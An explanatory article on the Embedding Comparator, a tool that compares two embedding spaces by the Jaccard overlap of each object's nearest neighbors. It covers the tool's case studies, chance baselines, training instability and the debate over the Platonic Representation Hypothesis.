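# The Embedding Comparator: a tool by Angie Boggust, Brandon Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan for comparing learned representations

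## What the Embedding Comparator does and how it works

The Embedding Comparator is an interactive tool that shows how two machine-learning models represent the same set of objects, such as words or images. For each object, it finds the other objects that each model places nearby and counts how many the two models have in common. It then puts the objects on which the models agree least, and those on which they agree most, at the top of the screen. Angie Boggust, Brandon Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is meant for people who need to know how two models differ, such as one model before and after further training, or two models that look equally good for a job.

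An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an object. The vectors that a model assigns to a set of objects make up its embedding space. Each vector can be pictured as a point, though it may have 300 coordinates. Training places related objects near each other, but they are not always related in dictionary meaning. A Google exercise for learners uses word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. In that space, "iii" is closer to "iv" than to "third", because writers use "iii" and "third" in different contexts even though their meanings are related. "Tao" and "way" are far apart for the same reason, although one translates the other.

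A single coordinate of such a vector is usually hard to interpret, so people tend to study what a model has learned about a word by looking at its k nearest neighbors, the k objects whose vectors are closest to the word's own. Closeness can mean straight-line (Euclidean) distance or cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

The other common approach is a projection, a flat picture of the whole space. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the two directions in which the points spread out most, and the same data always give the same picture. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep near neighbors together. A t-SNE picture depends on the user's settings and on chance, so two runs can look quite different. Any projection from 300 dimensions to two loses a lot of information, so dots that touch on the screen may be far apart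 in the original space.

Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan first described the tool in a December 2019 preprint, which drew on seven interviews with people who work with embeddings but included no user study. The published version, *Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2022), reported 13 interviews and a study in which 15 people tried the tool. It appeared in March 2022 at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI). According to the Web Science and Digital Libraries Research Group's *ACM International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI) Trip Report* (2022), the online conference featured 62 papers, of which two won the best paper award and three, including *Embedding Comparator*, received an honorable mention.

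### What embedding users did, and what they distrusted

The 13 interviewees came from several disciplines. Some were building or choosing models, while others, like a linguist who studies how English has changed, used embeddings to study data. Despite their different goals, 11 of the 13 picked objects by hand and compared those objects' neighbors across models.

The interviewees picked objects at random, or chose ones they expected to be hard for the model or to show an interesting difference. Many were uneasy about this, because hand-picking turns up only what the analyst already thought to look for, and other researchers could call it cherry-picking. To add some rigor, many also compared the two embeddings on a practical task, such as sorting texts by genre. Such a test can show which embedding does better at the task, but it gives little idea of how the two differ, and one interviewee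 called the procedure "embarrassingly empirical".

Nine of the 13 used projections, but some no longer trusted t-SNE because they could not tell real patterns from artifacts of the method. One had stopped using it entirely, saying, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE."

Alignment, the practice of rotating or otherwise transforming one embedding space to fit another, drew the same sort of complaint. The reason for aligning at all is that two separately trained models share no axes. The seventeenth coordinate in one has nothing to do with the seventeenth in the other, so subtracting one model's vector for a word from the other's gives a meaningless answer. The method that the interviewees mentioned, orthogonal Procrustes, looks for the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of points as close together as possible. Put the vectors of the n objects into the columns of two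 matrices, A and B. Procrustes then finds the matrix R that minimizes

$$\lVert RA - B \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The expression on the left adds up the squared differences between all matching entries, and the condition on the right allows R to turn or mirror the space but not stretch it. Peter Schönemann found the solution in 1964, as Cook (2026) recounts in *Aligning one matrix with another*. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Decomposing $BA^\top$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$ and leaving out the stretch $\Sigma$ gives $R = UV^\top$.

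One interviewee who had used Procrustes was reluctant to use it again, having found the expected story only some of the time, and could not tell whether the results reflected the embedding spaces or the method's unpredictability. Boggust and colleagues write that alignment algorithms can produce unreliable results, and they group Procrustes with t-SNE when they warn against non-deterministic tools. That grouping is not quite right, because the Procrustes formula involves no chance. MathWorld's *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem* notes that the solution is unique whenever $BA^\top$ is nonsingular (invertible), so in that case the same two matrices always give the same rotation.

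The weak point of alignment is its assumption that a single rotation relates the two spaces. For example, a flat embedding space might have three words at equal distances from the center, to the east, north and west. In a second model, the first two stay in place and the western word moves to the south. The best-fitting rotation turns the whole first space by about 27 degrees, so the two unchanged words appear to have moved after alignment. The effect is much smaller with thousands of words and only a few real changes, but every measured shift after alignment still depends on all the other words in the fit.

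From these interviews Boggust and colleagues drew five design goals:

1. Bring out similarities and differences systematically. This answers the worry about hand-picking. The ends of the range should come first, because, as one interviewee put it, "It is most interesting what happens at the extremes."
2. Show projections of both spaces. Most interviewees relied on them already, and one had stumbled on an unexpected structure in a projection and later wrote a paper about it.
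3. Compare neighborhoods object by object, since that is where the interviewees did most of their actual analysis.
4. Link the two kinds of view. Interviewees described them as one technique, but their tools made them draw the plot and look up the neighbors in separate steps.
5. Give deterministic, reproducible results, in response to the distrust of t-SNE and Procrustes.

The second and fifth goals conflict because people distrust some of the most popular projections. The tool therefore loads PCA first and lets users switch to t-SNE or UMAP with a click.

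### The score

The tool's answer to hand-picking is a number for every object, which its authors call local neighborhood similarity (LNS). Write $N_1(w)$ for the set of k nearest neighbors of object w in one embedding space and $N_2(w)$ for the set in the other. Then

$$\mathrm{LNS}(w) = \frac{|N_1(w) \cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w) \cup N_2(w)|}$$

This is the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, which is the number of neighbors they share divided by the number of distinct neighbors in the two sets combined. It runs from 0, when they share none, to 1, when they are identical. The paper describes the local neighborhoods as "reciprocal", which here means only that the comparison uses the neighbor lists from both spaces. Elsewhere, two objects are reciprocal neighbors when each appears in the other's list, but the formula does not require this.

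Suppose k = 5 and one model's nearest neighbors of "cold" are "winter", "ice", "snow", "frost" and "chilly", while the other's are "winter", "ice", "flu", "cough" and "fever". The lists share two words and together contain eight distinct words, so LNS is 2/8, or 0.25.

Two shared neighbors out of five would strike most people as 40%, not 25%, and the gap matters because the paper reports its scores as percentages. Converting one into the other is simple. If two lists of length k share s objects, together they hold 2k − s distinct ones, so LNS = s/(2k − s). Let m = s/k be the shared fraction. Dividing top and bottom by k gives

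$$\mathrm{LNS} = \frac{m}{2 - m}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad m = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LNS}}{1 + \mathrm{LNS}}$$

For "cold" this returns 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, as it should. At the tool's default of k = 50, a score of 0.18 means about 15 shared neighbors and a score of 0.40 means about 29. A word that is 40% similar across two models, in the paper's terms, therefore has more than half its neighbors in common between them.

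| Shared neighbors out of 50 | LNS |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 49 | 0.96 |

Ranking objects by m or by LNS gives the same order, since m rises whenever LNS rises. The choice of Jaccard therefore affects only how large the differences look.

The score compares lists of neighbors by name rather than comparing vectors across models, so the two spaces need no alignment and can have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly does not change the neighbor lists, so the scores stay the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists this property for the same measure, under the name k-NN Jaccard similarity.

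*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure of similarity between networks should disregard rotation and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear transformation. LNS meets both conditions because rotation and uniform scaling don't change which points are nearest to which, while stretching a space along one axis can.

Comparing neighbors by name also loses information. The score doesn't depend on distances, so if an object's 50 neighbors are close to it in one model and far from it in the other, the score is still 1 as long as they are the same 50. Nor does it depend on the neighbors' order, as noted in the survey, so two lists with the same five words in opposite order count as identical.

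LNS also doesn't measure how far a word has moved once it drops out of the k nearest neighbors. Suppose that with k = 5 two models rank a word's neighbors identically, except that the fifth and sixth have swapped places. The lists now share four words out of six, and LNS falls from 1 to 0.67. It would fall by the same amount if the fifth neighbor had moved to the far side of the embedding space. A larger k reduces the effect, since one such swap at k = 50 lowers LNS by only 0.04, but a word can still look more changed than it is if many of its neighbors move just past fiftieth place. Boggust and colleagues say they chose 50 as the default because it yielded insightful results across their experiments.

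### The screen

The paper uses the word "mean" as its example, comparing a model trained on English text from the early 1800s (model A) with one trained on text from the 1990s (model B). The user starts in the left sidebar by choosing a dataset, which fixes the vocabulary, and then the two models. Under each model, the tool draws a projection of that model's whole embedding space, with a dot for every word. Hovering over a dot shows its word.

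A histogram below the projections shows the LNS scores of all words in the vocabulary. If most scores fall toward the left, the two models represent most words differently. The bars are colored from red through yellow to blue so that the two extremes stand out, and the dots in the projections use the same colors. If the words that changed most are all in one region of the space, that region appears as a patch of color.

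Users can also set k, the distance measure and the projection method, and the rest of the screen updates immediately. It is worth varying k with the slider, because the score reflects a word's closest associates at k = 10 and its broad topic at k = 100, and a word can be stable in one but not the other.

The main part of the screen has two columns of small panels called dominoes, one per object. One column sorts the objects from least to most similar, and the other sorts them in reverse. Users can also search for a particular word with a search bar. The domino for "mean" has two scatter plots side by side, showing the word's 50 nearest neighbors in model A on the left and in model B on the right. Color distinguishes the neighbors that both models share from those that only one has. Lists above and below the plots show the same neighbors in order of distance, a ranking that the similarity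 score leaves out.

In the plot for model B, the neighbors of "mean" fall into two groups. The lower group seems to concern the mathematical mean, while the upper one relates to "convey" and includes neighbors also found in model A. The lists support this reading, with more mathematical words under B than under A. So in the later text, "mean" had kept an older sense and was also much closer to a mathematical one. The score could not have shown this, because a word that keeps one sense and gains another can get the same score as a word whose only sense has drifted halfway. The lists are also a useful check on the plots, which show parts of the same flat projections as the sidebar. A gap between two groups in a plot may come from the projection, whereas the lists are based on distances in the full space.

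Earlier versions of the tool used separate tables instead of dominoes to show the most similar objects, the least similar objects, and each object's common and unique neighbors. In early tests, users found it hard to keep matching entries across tables. A domino puts everything about one object in one place, and every domino has the same layout, so users can scroll past dozens of them and stop where something looks odd. Designers call a series of charts with the same layout small multiples.

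The two halves of the screen are linked. Pointing at the domino for "mean" highlights the word and its neighbors in both large projections, which shows whether they are tightly clustered or spread out. Drawing a loop around dots in a projection, or selecting a range of the histogram, limits the dominoes to the selected words. A user who notices a strange cluster in one model can therefore see within seconds which words it contains and how the other model represents them. The interviewees' earlier tools would have required another round of queries to do this.

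None of this needs much computing power. Finding the neighbors takes the most computation, and the tool does it in advance with a ball tree, a data structure that groups nearby points so that a search can skip most of the others. Boggust and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly d · n log n operations for n objects with d dimensions, and that computing the scores takes n · k. They say that the tool scales linearly with the number of objects, but this is strictly true only of the scoring. The difference hardly matters at the size of their case studies, about 6,000 objects with 300 dimensions, where scoring at k = 50 takes on the order of 300,000 steps. The paper gives no timings for vocabularies of a million words.

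Boggust and colleagues have also published the code, the data for their case studies and an online demonstration. Users can add their own model by preprocessing its embeddings with a Python script and then entering the model by hand in the tool's JavaScript file.

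## Three comparisons of word embeddings: sentiment training, two centuries of English, and news against Twitter

Three of the case studies by Boggust and colleagues compare word embeddings. They are based on tasks that the interviewees had described: finding out how further training changed a model, studying how a language changed, and choosing between two ready-made models.

### Film reviews

The first case involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing embedding further on data for a specific task. A machine-learning researcher who worked with Boggust and colleagues wanted to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researcher started with fastText, a published set of 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia, news and other web text, and fed them into an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. Training on 25,000 reviews from the Internet Movie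 Database then adjusted both the word vectors and the rest of the network. The trained network correctly classified 84.7% of another 25,000 reviews. Its accuracy on the training reviews was only slightly higher, at 85.4%, so most of what it had learned carried over to new text.

The comparison covers the 4,891 words that had a fastText vector among the 5,000 most frequent words in the reviews. In the projection of the fine-tuned space, the words whose neighbors changed most lie toward the outside. Positive words such as "gem" and "finest" are on the left, negative words such as "worst" and "insult" are on the right, and words whose neighbors hardly changed, such as "part" and "lights", are in the middle. The original fastText space does not separate positive and negative words this way.

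When the researcher selected the right-hand side of the plot, the dominoes showed which words had joined the negative group. One was "bore". Its closest neighbors in fastText included "bears" and "carry", as in "she bore the cost", but after fine-tuning they included "dull" and "waste". "Redeeming" changed from a favorable word to an unfavorable one, probably because reviewers often write that a film has "no redeeming qualities". Words that express little sentiment, such as "vietnam", "europe" and "cinematographer", kept their neighbors.

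On the left-hand side, the researcher noticed that "7" had moved close to positive adjectives, then searched for other numbers up to 100. In fastText, the numbers form one cluster. In the fine-tuned space, 2, 3 and 4 are on the negative side and 6, 7, 8 and 9 are on the positive side, which is expected if reviewers score films out of ten. Numbers such as 15 and 100 are in the middle.

Boggust and colleagues do not explain why the space split along a single line, but the arithmetic of training suggests a reason. The network has one output, p, its estimate of the probability that a review is positive. It computes p by squeezing a single score z into the range from 0 to 1. Let y be the right answer, 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let x be the vector of a word in the review. For the loss L that training minimized (binary cross-entropy), the slope with respect to x is

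$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

Training moves x a small step against this slope. The factor (p − y) is just a number, negative for positive reviews and positive for negative ones. A positive review therefore pushes the vectors of its words in whatever direction raises z, and a negative review pushes them in the direction that lowers it. Suppose that the direction that raises z is roughly the same everywhere, and call it g. With a step size of η, a word's total movement over all its occurrences i is then about

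$$\Delta x \approx \eta \, g \sum_i (y_i - p_i)$$

Every word would move along the same line, one way if it occurs mainly in positive reviews and the other way if mainly in negative ones. A word equally common in both would stay about where it was, because its updates would cancel. PCA would show this line clearly. The actual movements must be less regular, because in an LSTM the direction g depends on the surrounding words and the training method rescales each coordinate separately.

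This formula doesn't use a word's dictionary meaning, which would explain how "redeeming" could end up among the negative words. The formula may also explain why 10 is not among the numbers that changed, because reviewers write "out of 10" whatever they thought of the film. It doesn't explain as well why 1, the harshest score, is also missing from the list. Perhaps the many other uses of "1" weakened the effect.

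The most instructive example is the word "generous", which is discussed only in the preprint. It had become more negative after fine-tuning, which the researcher had not expected. Boggust and colleagues found a plausible explanation in the training reviews, which included phrases such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars". They quote only two such phrases, and could easily have checked how often "generous" occurs in negative and in positive reviews. Still, the tool had pointed to a word that few people would have thought to look up. The researcher had to read the reviews outside the tool, and the preprint lists links from words to training examples as a possible extension.

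### English from the 1800s to the 1990s

For the second case, Boggust and colleagues used HistWords, a published collection of word2vec embeddings with a separate model for each decade of English books from 1800 to 2000. They chose five decades and kept the 6,121 words that were among the 10,000 most frequent in each.

Between the 1900s and the 1990s, the neighbors of "gay" changed from words for happiness to words for homosexuality, and those of "major" changed from military words to words for importance. William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky, who made HistWords, had already reported both changes in 2016, using aligned embeddings and a measure designed for the purpose. The tool showed the same changes without alignment or a special measure. It also showed a change in "aids", once a neighbor of "assists" and later the name of a disease. Another known change is that of "nice", which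 moved from "refined" and "subtle" toward "pleasant" over the 19th century.

Changing k changed which groups of words scored high. At k = 12, "que" scored high because its closest neighbors in both models were the same few French words, a surprise in models trained on English books. At k = 100, the high scorers included "april" and "tuesday". Words in a small, tight group score high only while k is small, because a longer list must include words from outside the group, and those may differ between the two models.

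Across the whole vocabulary, similarity scores between the 1950s and the 1990s center on 40%, and computing words such as "file" and "artificial" changed most. Earlier decades are less similar to the 1990s. Scores for the 1800s center on 18%, and the only words above 50% are numbers. Boggust and colleagues take this to suggest that the use of other words changed far more than the use of numbers.

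### News and Wikipedia against Twitter

The third case compares two sets of word embeddings made with GloVe, a method that builds them from counts of how often words occur near each other. One set was trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire text and the other on 27 billion words of tweets. The comparison covers the 3,303 words that are among the 10,000 most frequent in both.

In UMAP projections, both the news and Twitter models have recognizable clusters of months, names, body parts and foods, so neither is obviously the worse model of English. The dominoes show differences in individual words. In the news model, "def" is short for "defeated", as in sports results, and its neighbors include "beats", "canada" and "usa". In the Twitter model, it is short for "definitely" and is close to "probably". "Solo" has its English sense in the news model but Spanish neighbors in the Twitter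 model, which suggests that the tweets were in more than one language. "Swift" means quick in the news model and refers to Taylor Swift in the Twitter model.

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the news model would probably suit long or formal customer reviews, and that the Twitter model might do better on casual ones with slang or several languages. This advice is sensible, but they did not test it by training a classifier on either model's embeddings. One test would be to train the same classifier on each model's embeddings and count how many predictions differ, which *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) calls downstream instability. Accuracy on labeled reviews would then show which model is better.

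The shared vocabulary is also a limitation for anyone choosing a model. The comparison omits about two-thirds of each model's 10,000 most frequent words because they are not frequent enough in the other model. The omitted words probably include much of the slang and Spanish that sets Twitter apart.

### From changed neighbors to changed meaning

All these readings depend on the assumption that a word has different neighbors because it is used differently in the texts. But neighbors can also differ because training usually involves chance, even though the score is deterministic. Word2vec, for example, starts from random vectors, so two models trained on the same text come out different.

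In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured how much embeddings differ between training runs. They trained word2vec three times on the same articles from the arts pages of *The New York Times* and looked up the ten nearest neighbors of "international". On average, two runs shared only four of the ten. That is an LNS of 0.25, lower than the typical score between the 1950s and the 1990s in HistWords, even though both runs used the same text.

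The two numbers are not directly comparable. "International" is a single example, the list is shorter, and the arts corpus has only about 28,000 sentences, while HistWords draws on a huge collection of books. But the comparison shows what is missing from the historical case, which is a score for two models of the same decade. *Word Embeddings* (2020) defines a word's instability as its average distance between embeddings that the same method produces independently from the same text. Applied to LNS, the idea gives a simple correction:

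$$C(w) = \overline{\mathrm{LNS}}_{\text{same decade}}(w) - \overline{\mathrm{LNS}}_{\text{different decades}}(w)$$

Each bar shows an average over several training runs. Suppose a word scores 0.40 between the 1950s and the 1990s. If two models of 1990s text give it 0.80, its use has probably changed a good deal, but if they give it 0.42, there is almost no change to explain. HistWords has only one model per decade, so Boggust and colleagues could not tell these cases apart.

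The finding about numbers needs the same check. In a larger experiment, Wendlandt and colleagues compared the neighbors of 2,521 words across different texts, methods and training runs. Numerals had the most stable neighbors of any part of speech, with 47% in common on average, compared with 31% for verbs and 30% for nouns. A statistical model that also accounted for the text and the method still linked numerals with higher stability. So numbers would probably head the list even if no time had passed. One likely reason is that a number's neighbors are mostly other numbers, and there are few to choose from.

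Instability is less of a concern in the other two cases. Wendlandt and colleagues found GloVe the most stable of the three methods they tested and word2vec much less stable, which favors the Twitter comparison, which uses GloVe, over the historical one, which uses word2vec. In the film-review case, the second embedding was trained from the first, so the differences between them don't come from independent random starts. However, when Wendlandt and colleagues trained an LSTM to label parts of speech, words with unstable vectors generally moved further than others. The distance a word moved may therefore partly reflect the quality of its starting vector, but this would not explain why words separated into positive and negative.

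A word's nearest neighbors depend on the choice of texts as well as on chance in training. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained 50 models for every combination of four methods, six collections of documents and three conditions. The documents either stayed the same, were shuffled, or were randomly sampled with replacement for each model. Shuffling added little variation, but resampling added a lot. In a collection of US appeals court opinions, the nearest neighbors of "abortion" concerned viability and surgery in one sample, jails and pain in another, and family members and body parts in a third. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over about 20 such samples. Their collections were small, and they found that larger ones give more stable results, so the effect on HistWords should be weaker, though a decade's neighbors still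 depend on which books are in the collection.

The study of word change has had similar problems. Researchers, including the HistWords team, had used embeddings to propose general laws of semantic change. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested three of these laws against a control condition in which no change could have taken place, so a real effect should vanish or shrink. The supposed tendency of frequent words to change less was largely a product of the embedding methods. The tendency of words with many senses to change more was largely a side effect of frequency, and the link between change and how typical a word is of its category was much weaker than earlier work had claimed.

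Boggust and colleagues propose no laws, but their finding that similarity falls as decades grow further apart would benefit from the same kind of control. Training noise alone could produce a steady decline only if it differed between decades. It may differ, because far fewer books survive from the 1800s than from the 1950s, and smaller collections give noisier embeddings. This noise could explain part of the drop from 40% to 18%, though English clearly did change in the meantime.

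Alignment starts from the same unstable embeddings, so none of this makes it the better choice. Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2020). Their method counts how many of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbors two embeddings share, which ranks words exactly as LNS would at k = 1,000. The other method aligns the spaces with Procrustes and measures how far each word has moved. They tested both mostly on tweets, split by the author's age, gender or occupation, by day of the week, or by year.

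They retrained the embeddings and checked how many of the words ranked as most changed stayed on the list. Neighbor overlap gave the more repeatable list in every split. Its results were also easier to interpret. When comparing younger and older authors, for example, it picked out "dam", which younger authors used like "damn" and older authors used for a barrier across a river. The top ten from alignment included several names, such as "leo", "cole" and "carter". Names are hard to match across embedding spaces, so they can seem to have moved even when their use is the same.

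The advantage was substantial in all splits only from about 250 neighbors upward, well above the tool's default of 50. This gap may matter less because the tool's vocabularies are much smaller. Fifty neighbors are 0.8% of the 6,121 words in the historical case, and 250 are about 0.6% of the smallest tweet vocabulary. Gonen and colleagues believe adjusting the number of neighbors to the vocabulary size should be enough, but they did not test this.

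A repeatable list may still be wrong. Results were mixed on two small sets of German words that people had rated for how much they had changed. The table gives the rank correlation with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Test set | Neighbor overlap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Change between subject areas (21 words) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Change over time (19 words) | 0.59 | 0.81 |

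Alignment did clearly better on change over time, the kind of change HistWords users care about. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 19 words, and the methods did equally well on a second measure, based on each word's rank in the whole vocabulary. *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis* (2022), a later study of parliamentary speeches, ran each of several methods ten times and again found neighbor overlap the most stable. But the words that neighbor overlap ranked as most changed between the 1990s and the 2010s included "simple", "called" and "people", and it is hard to see how those words changed.

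Gonen and colleagues write of changed usage rather than "meaning change", because a word can keep all its senses while a different one becomes dominant. They treat the words at the top of the list as candidates for a person to verify. Their wording also fits the tool's cases better. In the film reviews, "7" still means seven and "redeeming" still means making up for faults, but the words around them have changed. For "generous", someone went back to the text to find out why.

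*Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, a second 2016 paper by Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, compared a neighbor-based measure of change with a global one. According to Gonen and colleagues, it found that the neighbor-based measure suits changes with cultural causes better than shifts in the language itself. Many of the clearest changes found with the Embedding Comparator have cultural causes. The neighbors of "aids" changed because of a new disease, those of "file" because of computers, and those of "swift" because of a singer.

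## Emoji, molecules and the limits of neighbor overlap

The similarity score is computed from only two lists of neighbors, so the objects don't have to be words and the vectors don't have to come from training. In another case study, Boggust and colleagues compare two representations of 670 emoji. The first is emoji2vec, a published set of 300-dimensional vectors learned from text descriptions of the emoji. The second uses the pixels of each emoji's image as a vector of 1,296 numbers, since the images are 18 by 18 pixels with four numbers per pixel for color and transparency.

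The user in this case expected emoji2vec to group emoji by meaning and the pixels to group them by appearance. The second expectation was almost certain to be right, since raw pixels contain only appearance. The two groupings rarely coincided, which was less obvious in advance. Most emoji scored between 0 and 10%, and none scored above 40%, so no emoji had more than 28 of its 50 neighbors in common between the two representations. Faces scored highest, because they resemble each other in meaning as well as in shape and color. The lowest scorers were a mixed group that included a balloon and an alligator.

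The baseball emoji also scored low. In emoji2vec, its first neighbor is a golf flag, its 13th a dartboard and its 50th a game controller. In the pixel vectors, its first neighbor is a white circle, its 17th a birthday cake and its 50th a cow. Only the soccer ball is on both lists, which Boggust and colleagues attribute to its being white, round and related to sports.

The neighbors of the face wearing a medical mask include a hospital, an apple and an ambulance in emoji2vec, but crying and smiling faces in the pixel vectors. When the user pointed at the emoji's domino, the large projections showed that the faces were more tightly clustered than the health emoji. The looser clustering of the health emoji makes sense, because an ambulance is also a vehicle and an apple is also food. The pattern held in PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, so it was probably not an artifact of one projection.

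The grinning cat was among the emoji whose neighbors were most similar in emoji2vec and the pixel vectors. Its neighbors in emoji2vec were happy faces and animals, but the animals dropped out as the user lowered k to 20 and then to 10, so emoji2vec places it closer to happy faces than to animals. Its neighbors in the pixel vectors were human faces and cat faces. The shared neighbors were all grouped with the happy faces in emoji2vec, while in the pixel vectors some were grouped with the cats and others with the human faces.

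The tool was less useful for chemical molecules. Boggust and colleagues compared vectors from two variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an object into a short vector and then rebuild it. They first labeled the molecules with SMILES strings, which write a chemical structure as a line of letters and symbols, but the strings were too long for users to scan the dominoes quickly. Drawings of the molecules solved that problem. However, many molecules had such low scores that users could not tell from the ranking which ones differed most. For such cases, Boggust and colleagues suggest sorting in other ways or letting users supply a measure from their own field.

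### How much overlap chance produces

Boggust and colleagues do not report how many neighbors two unrelated models would share, but a short calculation from their figures gives the answer. Take one emoji and draw two random lists of 50 from the other 669. Each item on the first list has a 50/669 chance of being on the second, so the lists share 50 × 50/669 items on average, or about 3.7. For n objects the average is k²/(n − 1), and putting this into the formula for LNS gives

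$$\mathrm{LNS}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2(n-1) - k}$$

The table applies this to the emoji and to the three word comparisons at the default k of 50.

| Case | Objects | Neighbor list as share of the other objects | Shared by chance | LNS by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 670 | 7.5% | 3.7 | 3.9% |
| News and Twitter | 3,303 | 1.5% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 4,891 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
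| English by decade | 6,121 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 0.4% |

Many of the emoji scores are therefore close to chance. Individual scores would vary around the average even if the two representations were unrelated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if the objects of one model are shuffled at random, the number of shared neighbors follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. Under this distribution, 99.8% of the emoji scores would fall between 0 and 10%.

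The baseball's one shared neighbor, the soccer ball, is fewer than chance would produce on average, and about 60 of the 670 emoji would share one or none by luck alone. The soccer ball may well be on both lists for the reasons given, but chance alone could explain its presence. The order of the emoji at the bottom of the ranking needs no special explanation either, because the difference between one shared neighbor and five could easily be luck. The lists are still informative about each representation, since a golf flag and a white circle are sensible neighbors for a baseball.

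Scores from different vocabularies are not comparable, even at the same k. With 50 neighbors per list, a score of 5% means about five shared neighbors in any vocabulary. If the two models' neighbor lists were unrelated, nearly a third of emoji would share at least that many, but fewer than one in 10,000 words in a 6,121-word vocabulary would. The typical score of 18% between the 1800s and the 1990s is therefore far above chance, even if other factors lowered it.

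Subtracting the chance level would not fully solve the problem, because the lists also cover different shares of the vocabulary. Fifty neighbors are 7.5% of the other emoji, so many that the baseball's list includes a cow. They are only 0.8% of the 6,121 words, so the score for words measures agreement on much closer neighbors.

In a large vocabulary, low scores can also be hard to rank because many objects tie. At k = 50 the score can take only 51 values, and every object with no neighbors in common between the two embedding spaces scores 0. If the neighborhoods in the two spaces were unrelated, about two-thirds of 6,121 objects would tie at 0, and the share would be higher with more objects. This may have happened with the molecules, although Boggust and colleagues do not say how many there were.

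### From single objects to whole models

Other researchers average neighbor overlap over all objects to get one number for a pair of models. One early tool for this was *repcomp*, a Python package that Dan Shiebler released in 2018. The example on its PyPI page compares GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and news with GloVe vectors from Twitter, much like the third word case, and prints a single similarity figure. Boggust and colleagues point out that such a figure does not show which words differ.

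In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use a similar average to investigate their much broader hypothesis that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are two kinds of shadow, and good models of either should end up with similar representations of the things that cast them.

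Their measure is the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score. With N₁(i) and N₂(i) as the neighbor sets of item i in the two models, it is

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_1(i) \cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

For a single item, this score is the fraction of neighbors shared. It ranks items exactly as LNS does, but averages of the two measures can differ. Suppose one pair of models shares all neighbors for half the objects and none for the rest, while another pair shares half the neighbors of every object. The mutual score is 0.5 for both pairs, but average LNS is 0.5 for the first and 0.33 for the second. In an overview of measures, Huh and colleagues describe their score as intersection over union, which would make it an average of LNS, but their formula divides the size of the intersection by k. They present it as a variant of measures from three earlier works, one of them the survey *Similarity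 of Neural Network Models*.

The main experiment by Huh and colleagues resembles the emoji case, but uses trained networks instead of raw pixels. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked how many of each image's ten nearest images also had captions among the ten nearest to that image's caption. Better language models had more neighbors in common with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors in ten, and they left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

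Huh and colleagues chose neighbors over centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. CKA had shown only a weak trend. They argue that it is also stricter than necessary, since two models need not give exactly the same similarity between an orange and Bill Gates.

### The dispute over convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of this agreement would remain after correcting for chance. They derived a chance level of k/(n − 1) for the mutual score, which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 items. The chance level of CKA is a bigger problem because it rises with the number of dimensions, so larger models can look more alike even when they are unrelated. Huh and colleagues had also reported the best match among all pairs of layers,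 which favors deeper models because they have more pairs.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and found the best-matching layers again each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeded. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the mutual score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry or even in the distances between neighbors. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

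In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned how local this agreement is. They used the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbors in much larger collections. At k = 10, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. When they kept k at one-hundredth of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable.

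Their explanation is that a small collection offers few alternatives. Given a photo of a car, both models may pick the only other car available. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices are both reasonable but no longer match. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so more data does not lower every score this much.

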